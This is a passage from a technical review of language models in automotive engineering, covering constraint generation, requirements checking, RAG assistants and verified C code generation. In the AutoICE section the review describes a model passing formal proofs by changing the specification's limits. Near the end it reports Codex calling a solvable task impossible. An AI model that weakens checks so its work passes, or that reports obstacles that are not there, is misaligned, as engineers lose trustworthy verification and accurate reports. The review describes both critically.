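The automotive demonstration contains an error of this kind. Pan and colleagues call all five of its generated rules correct, but the one meant to check that a virtual machine has enough memory for its applications differs from the expert's version. The expert's rule adds up the memory that the applications need, while the generated rule compares each application's need with the machine's total memory separately. Two applications that need 3 GB each would therefore pass on a machine with 4 GB.

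*Optimizing Retrieval Augmented Generation for Object Constraint Language* (2025) recommends retrieving the relevant parts of the metamodel over fine-tuning, which is costly and may not carry over to new metamodels. Pan and colleagues describe splitting the data by rule, so the model may have trained on other rules for the same metamodels. The 74 test cases may therefore not have shown how well it handles new ones.

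Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?*, directly tested whether generated rules had the right meaning. They gave six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 115 requirements from fields such as airports and healthcare. They ran each generated rule on one instance that met the requirement and one that violated it. GPT-5 got 80 rules right with a plain prompt and 91, the best result in the study, when the prompt told it to reconstruct the diagram as a graph first.

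The models did much worse when a rule had to follow several links from one component to another. Accuracy was 76.9% for rules that needed no links, 71.9% for one link, 46.7% for two and 6.3% for three, though the last figure comes from only 126 outputs. The turbo boost rule needs two links, from processor to core and from core to virtual machine. Accuracy also fell as diagrams grew, from about 75% for two or three component types to 38% for eight or more. The Munich group's 2024 metamodel of a car with a central computer has more than eight component types.

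Some errors are easy to catch because a checking tool can reject a name that does not exist. One model, for example, wrote a rule about managers that followed a link named "employee", but the link in the diagram was "manager". Faulty logic is harder to notice because the rule may load normally. It affected four of the 24 rules that GPT-5 got wrong with the graph prompt. The order of the prompt also mattered, as DeepSeek V3.1 went from 30 correct rules to 85 when the researchers listed the same links before the component types instead of after them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now have successors, which may do better.

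### Checking changes and sequences of events

A car's hardware and software change after the first design, and each change has to fit what is already there. Petrovic, Mazur and Knoll (2025) tried GPT-4o on three such tasks in *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures*, running each test ten times.

The first task, which used the full pipeline, involved a car that needs two 8.3-megapixel cameras for supervised parking but has only one. GPT-4o writes rules from the reference configuration and adds the new camera to the model instance, and the checker tests whether the car qualifies. The car should qualify with a second 8.3-megapixel camera but not with a 2.1-megapixel one. The decision was right in all 10 runs, and the commands for installing the camera were right in 9 of 10.

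The other two tasks had no formal model. GPT-4o suggested suitable ways to modify a small face-detection program in 10 of 10 runs. When it compared the interfaces of two software components, it identified a mismatch in number types in 9 of 10 runs and a mismatch in message rates in 9 of 10. In only 3 of 10 runs did it identify that the components used different conventions for steering direction, a mistake that could turn a real car's wheels the wrong way. Both components used the same number type, and only the documentation revealed the steering mismatch.

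Petrovic and colleagues conclude that formal models lead to more correct answers. Their results do not establish this, because the score on the face-detection task was also 10 out of 10, and the camera decision only requires comparing two numbers.

The Munich group has since extended the checks to the order and timing of events. In the version Petrovic describes, a language model turns safety guidelines into rules such as "detection before braking" or "braking before 100", which means that braking may take at most 100 milliseconds. The language model also summarises the vehicle's behaviour as a chain of events, and a conventional program compares the chain with the rules. If the program finds a violation, the language model corrects the code and the check runs again.

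The test covered three faults: accelerating despite a detected pedestrian, braking without the necessary sensor input, and braking before detecting anyone. GPT-5 reached up to 100% successful checks and corrections, and Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma 4 31B reached 80% to 90% over ten runs. Three known faults are too few to estimate how often the method would miss an unexpected one. Petrovic also concludes that checking requirements takes seconds instead of minutes or hours, but reports no timed comparison with engineers and does not count the time people need to review the extracted models.

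### Omitted and misread requirements

The main objection to this approach is that the checker tests only what the language model extracted. In the turbo boost example, if the language model leaves out the link between core 0 and its virtual machine, the checker finds no safety-critical machine on any core, and the instance passes with turbo boost still on. In the 2025 test of instance generation, GPT-4o missed 4% of the links between objects and Llama 3.1 8B missed 31%. Leaving out a rule also lets violations pass. If one language model writes both the instance and the rules, a single misreading can affect both, and the checker will then find no conflict between them.

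Petrovic and colleagues argued in their 2024 report that formal checks, together with supervision and correction by the user, should largely make up for the language model's unreliability. Pan and colleagues add that experts can review the compiler's log of elements that do not fit the metamodel. That helps with invented elements, but an omitted link produces no log entry. The diagrams in the newer version are better for finding omissions, because an engineer can compare them with the original text. None of these studies measured how many omissions engineers find that way, and a careful comparison would use up some of the time saved.

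Faulty rules are easier to catch. In 2024, Pan and colleagues planned to generate test instances that should pass and others that should fail, similar to the pairs Attarwala and colleagues later made by hand. A test instance with two 3 GB applications on a 4 GB virtual machine would have exposed the faulty memory rule.

### Faults in the requirements themselves

Even a perfect translation would preserve any mistake in the original text. Obstbaum and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to refine raw requirements, structure them formally and derive test cases from them. The 2025 survey by Petrovic and colleagues lists this work under quality control but gives no results for it. The survey also includes a questionnaire answered by nine people, seven of them from industry. All nine used generative AI, but only one used it for requirements. Petrovic and colleagues suggest that the others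 rely on commercial services, and that companies do not want to share their requirements externally.

Recent evaluations from other industries suggest how current models would do. Shefa and colleagues took 13 requirements for a mechanism on the International Space Station and had three evaluators judge them by seven criteria, such as whether each requirement was necessary, complete and unambiguous. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then each did the same evaluation 100 times, given a simple prompt, a project description and an account of how the mechanism would operate.

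In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the problems the evaluators had identified and raised a false alarm on 11% of the items without a problem. GPT-5 found 47%, with false alarms on 24%. The newer GPT-5.5 found only 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 was 74% accurate, but a program that never reported a problem would have been equally accurate.

Results varied widely by type of problem. Claude Opus 4.7 found about half of the ambiguous requirements, but it missed around nine in ten of those that misrepresented the underlying need and identified none of the unnecessary ones. Ambiguity is often visible in the wording, whereas judging necessity requires knowing what the customer wants. The set had only 13 requirements, so a few disputed judgements could change these figures considerably. The models generally found more of the problems in a second set of 20 requirements that students had written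 in a hurry, and GPT-5 found 61% of them. Carmakers can therefore expect more help with rough drafts than with text that experienced engineers have already reviewed.

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) examines classification and traceability. Five small models sorted user feedback into types such as bug reports and feature requests, with a best F1 score of 0.74. They did worse at recognising comments about qualities such as usability and reliability, where the best score was 0.55. When the models turned feedback into written requirements, they sometimes added demands that no user had made.

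For traceability, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 searched developers' discussions about the programming language Rust for messages related to a given goal or task. GPT-5.5 did best on tasks, where on average 91% of its five highest-ranked messages were relevant. For broader goals, the best figure was 73%. The search was easier than it would be in a car project, because it covered only discussions already associated with the right topic. Dąbrowski and colleagues could not measure how many relevant messages the models missed, because nobody had a complete list. For a carmaker, that number matters more than the share of top results that are relevant, because a missed link can hide code that a changed requirement affects.

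## Answering questions from manuals, standards and design documents

Missed links also cause problems when engineers ask an assistant a direct question, such as which test a regulation prescribes or which fuse protects the gearbox. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so their answers depend on the passages the search finds. Vehicle documents are hard to search because much of their meaning lies in tables, drawings and references to other pages.

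### From a PDF to an answer

The software converts each document, usually a PDF, to plain text and splits it into chunks of about a paragraph before indexing it. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts each question in the same way, and the software picks the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.

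This comparison is fast but crude, so some systems add a second step. The system in *Adopting RAG for LLM-Aided Future Vehicle Design* (Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues, 2024) first picks 32 chunks. A slower model then scores each chunk together with the question, and only the best three go to the language model that writes the answer.

A model answering questions about a regulation can go wrong when the search misses a paragraph that another paragraph relies on. In UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking in passenger cars, paragraph 6.6 covers the pedestrian test but relies on paragraph 6.3.2, which specifies the pedestrian dummy. If an engineer asks how to set up the test and the search returns both paragraphs, the model can describe the whole set-up. If the search returns 6.6 and two similarly worded paragraphs about other tests, the model lacks the dummy's specification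 and may make one up. The answer could still cite a genuine paragraph, so the engineer would have little reason to doubt it.

Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Think Inside the Chunk*, use this chain of references as an example and describe a similar problem with tables. A table that runs over two pages often becomes two tables after conversion. If the second has no column headings, the model may be unable to determine whether a speed applies to a loaded or an empty car. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) warns that searching separate chunks of an engineering standard can find relevant fragments and still lead to answers that break the standard. Text search also misses charts and drawings, a limitation *TechRAG* (2026) describes for research papers on tyres and vehicle dynamics.

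Cars also come in many variants, whose manuals use much the same wording. *Less Is More* (2026) gives examples of questions that require a photo and two vehicle manuals. In one, the system gave generic text about control units instead of naming the petrol engine's 94-pin connector. In another, it found gearbox fuse SB12 but missed a second relevant fuse, SC6, in a different holder. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, marked the fuse answer correct under a rule that allows partial answers. A mechanic who checked only SB12 could wrongly rule out a blown fuse.

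### Owner's manuals and quality tickets at BMW

*CarExpert* (Rony, Süß and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind from BMW and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The system answers drivers' questions, but assistants built for engineers involve the same search problem. Its index held 3,537 paragraphs from the owner's manual, with a median length of 38 words, and 587 from support pages, product descriptions and press articles.

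CarExpert retrieves three paragraphs and prepares two answers. One is a passage copied from them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the other. A final component chooses between the two answers, favouring text close to the retrieved paragraphs. It made the same choice as human annotators 87% of the time.

Search was the weaker part. For 47% of the questions in 60 test dialogues, the best search model's top result was the paragraph that annotators had marked as relevant. The published ranking scores imply that this paragraph was among the top three results for only 56% to 61% of questions, so the answering model did not receive it for about four questions in ten. Other paragraphs may sometimes have contained the answer too.

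An answer that stays close to its source can still be wrong if it uses the wrong source. When a user asked CarExpert how long charging from 10% to 100% takes at 22 kW, the copied answer was "less than 40 minutes" and the generated one was 34 minutes. The first figure probably comes from the time for charging from 10% to 80% at maximum power, which another CarExpert answer gives as less than 40 minutes. Both times are too short for a large electric car, because 40 minutes at 22 kW supplies under 15 kilowatt-hours, a small part of its battery.

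Copying did help when the question was how to leave the car while driving on the highway. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer was to press the button, while the copied text began with stopping the car. Rony and colleagues judged copied text safer in a car, so they chose a default set-up in which half the answers were copied, although another set-up produced answers closer to the reference answers.

Two years later, *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could check CarExpert's answers. BMW experts wrote questions from a manual of 4,914 paragraphs and labelled 103 answers for relevance to the question and consistency with the retrieved text. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 90% of the relevance labels and 92% of the consistency labels. These figures measure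 GPT-4's agreement with the experts, not the quality of CarExpert's answers. They are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers the experts accepted, because a model that approved every answer would agree with the experts on that same share.

The choice of judge matters a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used in a simulated discussion among several judges, agreed with the experts on 93% of relevance labels but only 21% of consistency labels. The evaluation used only questions that a single paragraph could answer, so it left out cases like the pedestrian test, where the answer is in two places. Giebisch and colleagues show one case where CarExpert failed to combine passages from the manual.

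*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026), BMW's next study, used documents written by and for the company's own specialists. It compared four models on 1,417 questions about car manuals and 2,294 about vehicle-quality tickets, which are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. It tested each model unchanged, with RAG, with fine-tuning on BMW's data, and with both. RAG was the most effective and cheapest overall. It also brought Meta's open Llama models level with GPT-4o, which matters to companies that want to run a model themselves.

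The comparison of costs includes the user's time. If the user checks each answer, sometimes retries after a wrong one and otherwise looks up the answer by hand, the expected cost is:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of running the system once, V is the cost of checking an answer, and H is the cost of finding the answer by hand. R is the chance that the user retries after a wrong answer, and S is the share of answers that are correct. Sturm and colleagues set V at $0.10 and H at $1. On the quality tickets, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, more than the $1 assumed for finding the answer by hand.

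Under this formula, the system saves money whenever S is greater than (G + V)/H. If running the model costs almost nothing, it has to be right only about one time in ten. The unadapted model must therefore have been wrong about nine times in ten or more, unless it was expensive to run. The threshold is so low because the formula assumes that users recognise every wrong answer for ten cents. It leaves out the cost of acting on an unnoticed wrong answer, which in engineering could be much higher than the dollar saved.

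The test also favors RAG because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single ticket or manual section, so one successful retrieval was enough to answer it. GPT-4o graded the answers too. Real users ask in their own words and may need information from several documents. *A Rag-Based Automotive Sector AI Assistant for Enhanced Information Retrieval* comes closer to real use by testing on transcripts of 487 customer-service calls.

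### Standards and regulations

Zolfaghari and colleagues tested the 2024 Munich system with the two-step search, a chatbot for compliance questions, on five questions about the vocabulary part of ISO 26262. They gave one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half a point if only the answer was correct. With GPT-4o, the chatbot scored 4.5 out of 5. It scored 2 with either Llama 3 or Mistral, which can run on a company's own machines, and 1.5 with Mixtral. Mixtral took 132 seconds per question, against 11 to 20 for the other models.

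In one question, a fault occurs at time 3, the car detects it at time 6, and the diagnostic test interval is 2. The fault detection time interval is 3, the time from the fault to its detection, and the test interval doesn't affect the answer. Only Mixtral got this wrong. Zolfaghari and colleagues call the results of Llama 3 and Mistral acceptable for models that run on modest hardware. Five questions are too few to rank models, but a score of 2 out of 5 on a standard's definitions is a poor basis for compliance advice.

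Liu, Kang and Han (2024), in *Optimizing RAG Techniques for Automotive Industry PDF Chatbots*, also used local models, intended for factories with limited computing power. They improved the handling of multi-column pages, shortened the retrieved text and built an agent that can assess its own retrieval. They report that their system did clearly better than basic RAG on technical reports and company regulations at finding the right passages, answering the question asked and staying faithful to the text. An assistant can do well on all these measures and still give a wrong answer if the document is out of date.

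In 2026 the Munich group addressed the cross-references with RegulaRAG, described in *Think Inside the Chunk*. While building the index, RegulaRAG follows each reference in a chunk, then the references in the paragraphs it reaches, up to 50 items in all. It adds their text to the chunk, so retrieving paragraph 6.6 also retrieves 6.3.2. It also rejoins split tables, which it finds through phrases such as "the following table", and puts the selected passages back in the regulation's order.

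The researchers tested RegulaRAG on writing test scenarios that comply with Regulation No. 152. It averaged 82.99 on their own scoring scale. The second-best system, which used no retrieval, averaged 57.94, and the other retrieval systems scored lower. RegulaRAG needed 14,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per query, while systems that build a large graph of the document's contents needed up to 500,000.

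Zolfaghari and colleagues expect the method to work on other UN regulations with little more than new prompts. This is plausible because these regulations share a numbering style, but they tested the method on only one regulation, using a test set they compiled themselves. Company specifications with inconsistent numbering would be a harder test.

### Software models and diagrams

*Querying Large Automotive Software Models* (Mazur, Radermacher and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to answer engineers' questions about the design of software without a prebuilt index. The first gives the language model the entire design file. The second gives an agent tools to search the file and read it 50 lines at a time.

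The file was an open metamodel for analysing the timing of vehicle software. It had 384 classes (component types) in 13,572 lines, or about 118,000 tokens. Most of the 20 questions asked for the fields of a class, often including those it inherits from more general classes. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers, including its own, and the researchers spot-checked some.

| Model | Correct with whole file | Correct with agent |
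|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 10% |

Searching requires a model that uses its tools well. GPT-4o mini failed to answer 13 of the 20 questions because it reached the limit of 100 steps. In 12 of those cases, it kept scrolling down instead of searching. The most common fault among wrong answers was to stop after one or two levels of inheritance and leave out the remaining fields. With only 20 questions, the difference between 80% and 90% is two questions, which means little.

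Mazur and colleagues conclude that the agent uses far fewer tokens, roughly 660 to 1,080 per question against at least 119,000. The agent's figure is too low to be the full count and probably covers only its first step. A single 50-line view of this file takes more than 400 tokens, and GPT-4.1 mini's average output of 18 tokens is too short to list a class's fields and their types. The agent may well use fewer tokens, but the study does not show how many fewer. Its advantage is clearer for files too large to fit in a model's context window.

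Some designs exist only as pictures. Petrovic and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that the original files for older products may be lost, and that regulations show some test values only in illustrations. In *Multi-modal Summarization in Model-Based Engineering*, Petrovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models an image of a 29-class diagram of a car's central computer, drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs.

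Seven models listed all 29 classes, but only two correctly gave all the properties and functions of one class. Five could not trace the chain of relations from the camera to a component. For the last question, the researchers removed three classes from the diagram, leaving blank spaces, and asked for the differences between the two versions. In the paper's results table, nine models missed the change and two small open models, InternVL2-8B-MPO and Qwen2 VL 7B, found it. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that all the models missed it.

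InternVL2 was the only model to answer every question correctly. It ran on a single rented graphics processor and took about 3 seconds to extract information from a diagram and 9 seconds to compare two. A test on one diagram is little evidence for choosing a model, and the other models tested date from 2024 or earlier. But engineers need to compare versions when a design changes, and a missed deletion could leave code in the car for a component that no longer exists.

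### Writing comments, descriptions and change summaries

There is little evidence on using language models to write documentation for vehicle software. The 2025 survey lists a study by Abdalla and colleagues (2024) in which language models turned the requirements for a simple vehicle function into a design model and code documentation, but the survey gives no measure of the documentation's quality. Most evidence comes from general software. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) reviews 57 papers from four leading venues, covering code summaries, comments and commit messages (short notes that describe a change to the code).

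Most of the papers report better results than earlier methods, often by a wide margin. In one comparison on commit messages, retrieving similar examples improved the results, but too many examples made them worse. Other researchers trained a model to update comments when the code changes, which would be useful for cars that stay in production for years. Radosky and Polasek conclude that the models help people do existing tasks faster and better, which they call "evolution rather than revolution".

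BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, the usual scores for generated documentation, are a poor guide to whether it is correct because they mainly measure how closely its wording matches a reference text. A comment that cites REQ_ENG_010 instead of REQ_ENG_001 would score almost perfectly but send a reviewer to the wrong requirement. Many studies add human graders, but often only two to eight, who see a sample of the output.

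Summaries written from code can also mislead safety reviewers. If a function wrongly accepts an engine speed of 6,500 revolutions per minute, an accurate summary will describe 6,500 as the limit. A reviewer who reads the summary instead of the requirement could mistake the fault for the intended design.

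## Generating vehicle code from specifications

Since 2024, researchers have had language models write vehicle code directly from specifications. The main difficulty is checking whether the code is correct. The Swedish truck maker Scania has tried proving it correct, using modules from its own trucks. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tried running tests and simulations and sending the errors back to the model.

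### Proving code for three truck modules

Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo to write three modules that Scania already had in production. One warns of a low oil level (200 lines of code in Scania's version), one activates the brake lights (400 lines), and one starts a backup system when the power steering fails (150 lines). Scania has not published its versions, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

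The models received descriptions of each module in up to three forms. Here is one brake-light requirement, slightly shortened, in all three:

- High-level English: if there is a brake light request, the truck's lights must come on.
- Low-level English: in the normal state, or in an emergency with limited functionality, enable the brake lights unless the supply voltage is low.
- Formal: `((operationalState == NORMAL_OPERATION || operationalState == EMERGENCY_STOP_LIMITED) && supplyVoltageLevel != VOLTAGE_LOW) ==> brakeLightEnabled == TRUE`

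The formal version is written in the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL), a notation for stating what a C function must do. The long arrow means "implies". A tool called Frama-C uses such rules and the code to derive logical statements, called proof goals, that must all be true if the code obeys the rules. Automatic solvers then try to prove each goal. If they prove them all, the code meets the formal specification for every input the specification allows, which testing cannot normally show. If a goal remains unproved, the code may be wrong, or the solvers may have run out of time.

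These modules suit the method because they are simple. The ECU calls each one every 10 milliseconds, and the module reads its inputs, does some calculations and writes its outputs, without loops or recursion. The researchers simplified them further by replacing calls to the truck's shared database with ordinary variables.

Patil and colleagues designed their approach, spec2code, as a loop in which the compiler and Frama-C send errors back to the model, but this first trial left out the loop. Each model made one attempt at each module with every combination of the three forms, producing 42 programs in total. The table gives the number of goals proved out of the total, with a dash for programs that did not compile. The totals vary because Frama-C derives the goals from the code as well as the rules.

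| Input | Oil level, GPT-4-turbo | Oil level, GPT-3.5 | Brake lights, GPT-4-turbo | Brake lights, GPT-3.5 | Steering, GPT-4-turbo | Steering, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level English | 5/23 | 11/22 | 13/26 | 11/24 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Low-level English | 23/29 | – | 39/40 | – | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Both English forms | 23/29 | – | 30/30 | – | 8/8 | – |
| ACSL | 33/33 | 21/27 | 41/50 | 41/43 | 6/18 | 8/8 |
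| ACSL and high-level | 24/29 | 18/27 | 41/52 | 38/42 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| ACSL and low-level | 18/25 | – | 39/40 | 13/30 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| All three | 23/29 | – | 40/52 | 39/40 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

Twelve of the 42 programs have a complete proof, and ten of those are for the steering backup, the smallest module. Patil and colleagues write in their conclusion that formal verification succeeded for two of the three modules, but their tables show at least one complete proof for each module. They do not explain the difference.

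Programs generated from high-level English alone never had more than half of their goals proved. This is understandable, since the high-level brake-light requirement mentions neither the truck's state nor its supply voltage. The other comparisons are less reliable because each result comes from a single program, and the researchers had set the models to vary their output. Adding both English forms to the ACSL rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's result for the oil-level module from 33 of 33 goals proved to 23 of 29, but raised its result for the steering module from 6 of 18 to 8 of 8, and a second attempt might have reversed both changes.

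### What a proof leaves out

The formal brake-light rule specifies when the lights must be enabled, but not when they must be disabled. A program that always kept them enabled would satisfy the rule, even when the supply voltage is low. Frama-C would accept such a program unless another of the module's 17 formal rules forbids it.

Patil and colleagues compared the generated programs with Scania's originals, using a tool meant to show that two programs behave identically. The tool could not show this for any of the generated programs. One reason was that the generated code stored some values in global variables that the originals kept local. The researchers also found that the formal specification did not cover everything the original code does, so a program could meet it and still behave differently from the original in ways the specification left open.

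The same tool sorted five proved steering programs from GPT-4-turbo into three groups of equivalent programs. Patil and colleagues conclude that the specification allowed several interpretations. The tool can put equivalent programs in different groups if their structures differ, so the five programs may reflect fewer than three interpretations.

Even a simple specification can have a gap. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) explains ACSL with a function that adds two numbers. The English description allows numbers up to a million, but the formal specification covers only numbers up to 1,000. A function that added correctly up to 1,000 and returned zero for anything larger would therefore pass formal verification.

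The model has only the specification to work from, without the knowledge of the truck that lets a programmer fill in what the specification leaves out. Patil and colleagues think complete specifications are rare in industry, and ask whether writing them would take more effort than the generated code saves.

### Repairing code that fails the proof

VeCoGen, a tool from Scania and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, gives a language model an English description and ACSL rules for a program and asks for ten candidates. The tool compiles each one and runs Frama-C on it. If none passes, the tool selects one of the candidates that passed the most unit tests, sends it back to the model with the error messages, and asks for ten new versions. It repeats this up to ten times.

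Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tested VeCoGen on 15 programming-contest problems that have short solutions without loops. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it solved nine problems at the first attempt, three more after one round of repair and another after three rounds, for a total of 13. Part of that gain came from having more attempts, because generating 100 candidates per problem without repair solved 12.

Detailed error messages made little difference to the number of problems solved. One variant gave the model only the English description and reported failures without details. The model still solved 13 of the 15 problems, but took about 5,400 seconds in total, compared with 3,700 when it had the formal rules and full error messages. With only the formal rules, it solved eight. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that a company could run itself, solved all 15. Contest problems are public, so their solutions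 may have been in the models' training data.

Results on vehicle code were much more uneven. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with four prompting styles on three industrial modules. Of the 800 programs generated for each module, 540 passed formal verification for one module, 59 for another and 46 for the third. A company can discard programs that fail, so even a 6% pass rate may be usable if the specification is complete and computing time is cheap. These figures combine all ten models, so the best model presumably had a higher pass rate.

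Some of the programs broke Scania's rules for writing modules, for example by reading a signal more than once. If the signal changes between reads, the module can use two different values in the same cycle.

#### Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two Scania modules

A function can be proven to return the right result and still call other functions it should not. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a monitor that should switch off its own warning but calls a function that changes a different signal. They wrote 17 rules to prevent such mistakes, drawing on faults that earlier work had found in generated code. An engineer lists the functions a module may call and the order of the calls, and a new checker, VerNFR, checks the code against many of the rules, though it cannot yet check the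 order of the calls.

The work is part of *FormAI*, a project led by Scania that received about 7 million kronor from Vinnova, Sweden's national innovation agency, for the three years to November 2026.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o write code for two modules, one that blocks a gearbox when the motor might overspeed and one that warns of low steering fluid. They put each program through four checks: compilation, proof with Frama-C, a MISRA C check and VerNFR. All the programs compiled. The table compares them with the versions Scania's engineers wrote.

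| Module | Author | Proof | MISRA C check | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scania engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Scania engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

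Claude Sonnet 4.6's code passed every check on the gearbox module, including a MISRA C check that the engineers' code failed. On the steering-fluid module, neither model's code had a complete proof after ten minutes, while the proof for the engineers' code took about eight seconds. The timeouts do not show that the generated code is wrong. Claude's version was about twice as long as the engineers', and the model has to write the extra annotations that Frama-C normally needs for any helper functions. These were preliminary experiments without a repair loop, and each result in the table is for a single program.

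The steering-fluid module is a version of the 2024 oil-level module, for which GPT-4-turbo wrote code that had a complete proof. The researchers removed the calls to the truck's database for the 2024 trial but kept them in 2026. Keeping them probably made the task harder, which suggests that the 2024 result was partly due to the simplification.

In the 2026 study, writing the specifications and proving the existing code against them took about two person-weeks per module. For the steering-fluid module, Amilon and colleagues needed 271 lines of specification for 88 lines of C. Of the specification lines, 109 describe database and other external functions, and other modules can reuse some of these lines. The requirements document was poor, so the researchers consulted the existing code to resolve ambiguities. A new function would have no existing code to consult, so its specification would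 probably take longer to write. Generating 88 lines of C saves little effort compared with writing the specification, unless the company would need the specification anyway for a proof.

#### Letting the model write the specification

The model can also write the formal rules, so that engineers don't have to write them by hand. In *AutoICE* (2025), a language model writes C code from an English requirement, adds rules in ACSL, and revises the result when Frama-C reports errors. Its instructions for repair are to make the annotated code verifiable, which it can do by changing the rules. Suppose a function accepts an engine speed of 6,500 revolutions per minute when the requirement sets a maximum of 6,000. The proof fails if the rule states the correct limit, but succeeds if the model raises the rule's limit to 6,500.

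*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes VeriGen-C, a tool that at first revises only the rules. After at least two such attempts, it may change the code as well. The main measure therefore counts a program as a success only if it passes the proof and matches the original requirement. The check for that match is also automatic, so the measure is only as reliable as that check.

Having a model write the proof is safer than having it write the specification, because a proof tool can reject a mistaken proof but can't detect a specification that misstates what the user wanted. In *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware keep the user's specification and use one language model to write the program and another to help prove it correct. The proof assistant Rocq checks each step of the proof.

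### Tests and simulation in the loop

Without a formal specification, generated code can instead be tested by running it. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built a loop around Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that they ran on their own computer because carmakers' data is sensitive. They had it write C++ code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead.

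The user describes the inputs, outputs and required behaviour in structured files. The model writes the code, which then has to pass four checks:

1. A structure check looks for the main function under the expected name.
2. A compiler looks for errors of syntax and type.
3. The code checker Cppcheck looks for likely bugs and MISRA violations.
4. Unit tests compare the function's outputs with the expected ones.

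After each failed check, the model receives an error report and tries again. For unit tests, the report leaves out which case failed, because the model might otherwise write code that handles only that case. Code that passes all four checks goes into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it controls a vehicle following a car that behaves randomly. A monitoring program compares the results with the required distance and acceleration.

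In three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass the four checks. The structure and compilation checks took two iterations each, Cppcheck took 4.3 and the unit tests took eight. Kirchner and Knoll do not describe the individual errors, so it is unclear what the model got wrong in the unit tests. In the simulator, all three programs kept a distance of about 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and stayed below the acceleration limit of 5 m/s².

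Kirchner and Knoll conclude that the framework can generate code automatically while ensuring compliance with safety-critical requirements. Three programs for one function, tested only in simulation, are not enough to support that. The 10-metre target is also questionable because the standard they used, ISO 15622, sets the minimum distance partly by time, so it grows with speed. With a minimum gap of one second, for example, 10 metres is enough only up to 36 km/h. The results show distances and accelerations over time, but not whether the cars kept the required time gap.

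Their loop can find only those faults that somebody has written a check for. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) addresses the same problem for automated driving, where it is harder because nobody can list every traffic situation in advance. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has a more modest aim. It compares six models and proposes automatic sanity checks to reduce the work of human reviewers, who still make the decision.

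### Invented signals

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would invent signal names. They asked the models to write a Python program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use the Vehicle Signal Specification, a public catalogue of standard signal names from the industry group COVESA. It needed only two signals, one for the bonnet and one for the wiper mode.

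The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex three prompts with increasing amounts of help. After each failure, they sent the error message back, up to four times. Each program started with a score of 1 and lost 0.2 for an error that stopped it from compiling or running and 0.1 for a wrong or misused signal.

With a one-sentence prompt, all three models invented signals, and none produced a working program. The scores rose from 0.1 or 0.2 to at most 0.5. An error message can show that a name is wrong without giving the right one, and some repairs only replaced one invented name with another. Codex first tried to import a function called `subscribe_signal` and then one called `subscribe_to_signal`, neither of which existed in that library.

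The second prompt included a list of 20 real signals. The models stopped inventing signals, but all of them used `Wiping.System.Mode` where the task needed the similar `Wiping.Mode`. This mistake is harder to catch automatically because both signals exist.

The third prompt added a code template with the correct imports and two gaps to fill. GPT-4o's first program tried to set a signal that programs may only read. Its second used the wrong wiper signal, and its third worked. GPT-4.1's first program assigned a number to a signal that takes text, and one repair corrected this. Codex never succeeded and eventually reported that the task was impossible with the signals provided, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had solved it with the same signals.

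Codex's last program scored 0.9 even though it left the wipers running with the bonnet open, so the score is a poor measure of whether the code is usable. The study covers only one task and cannot show how often such errors occur. But it does show that giving a model the project's real interface helps, which a company can do with its own signal files.

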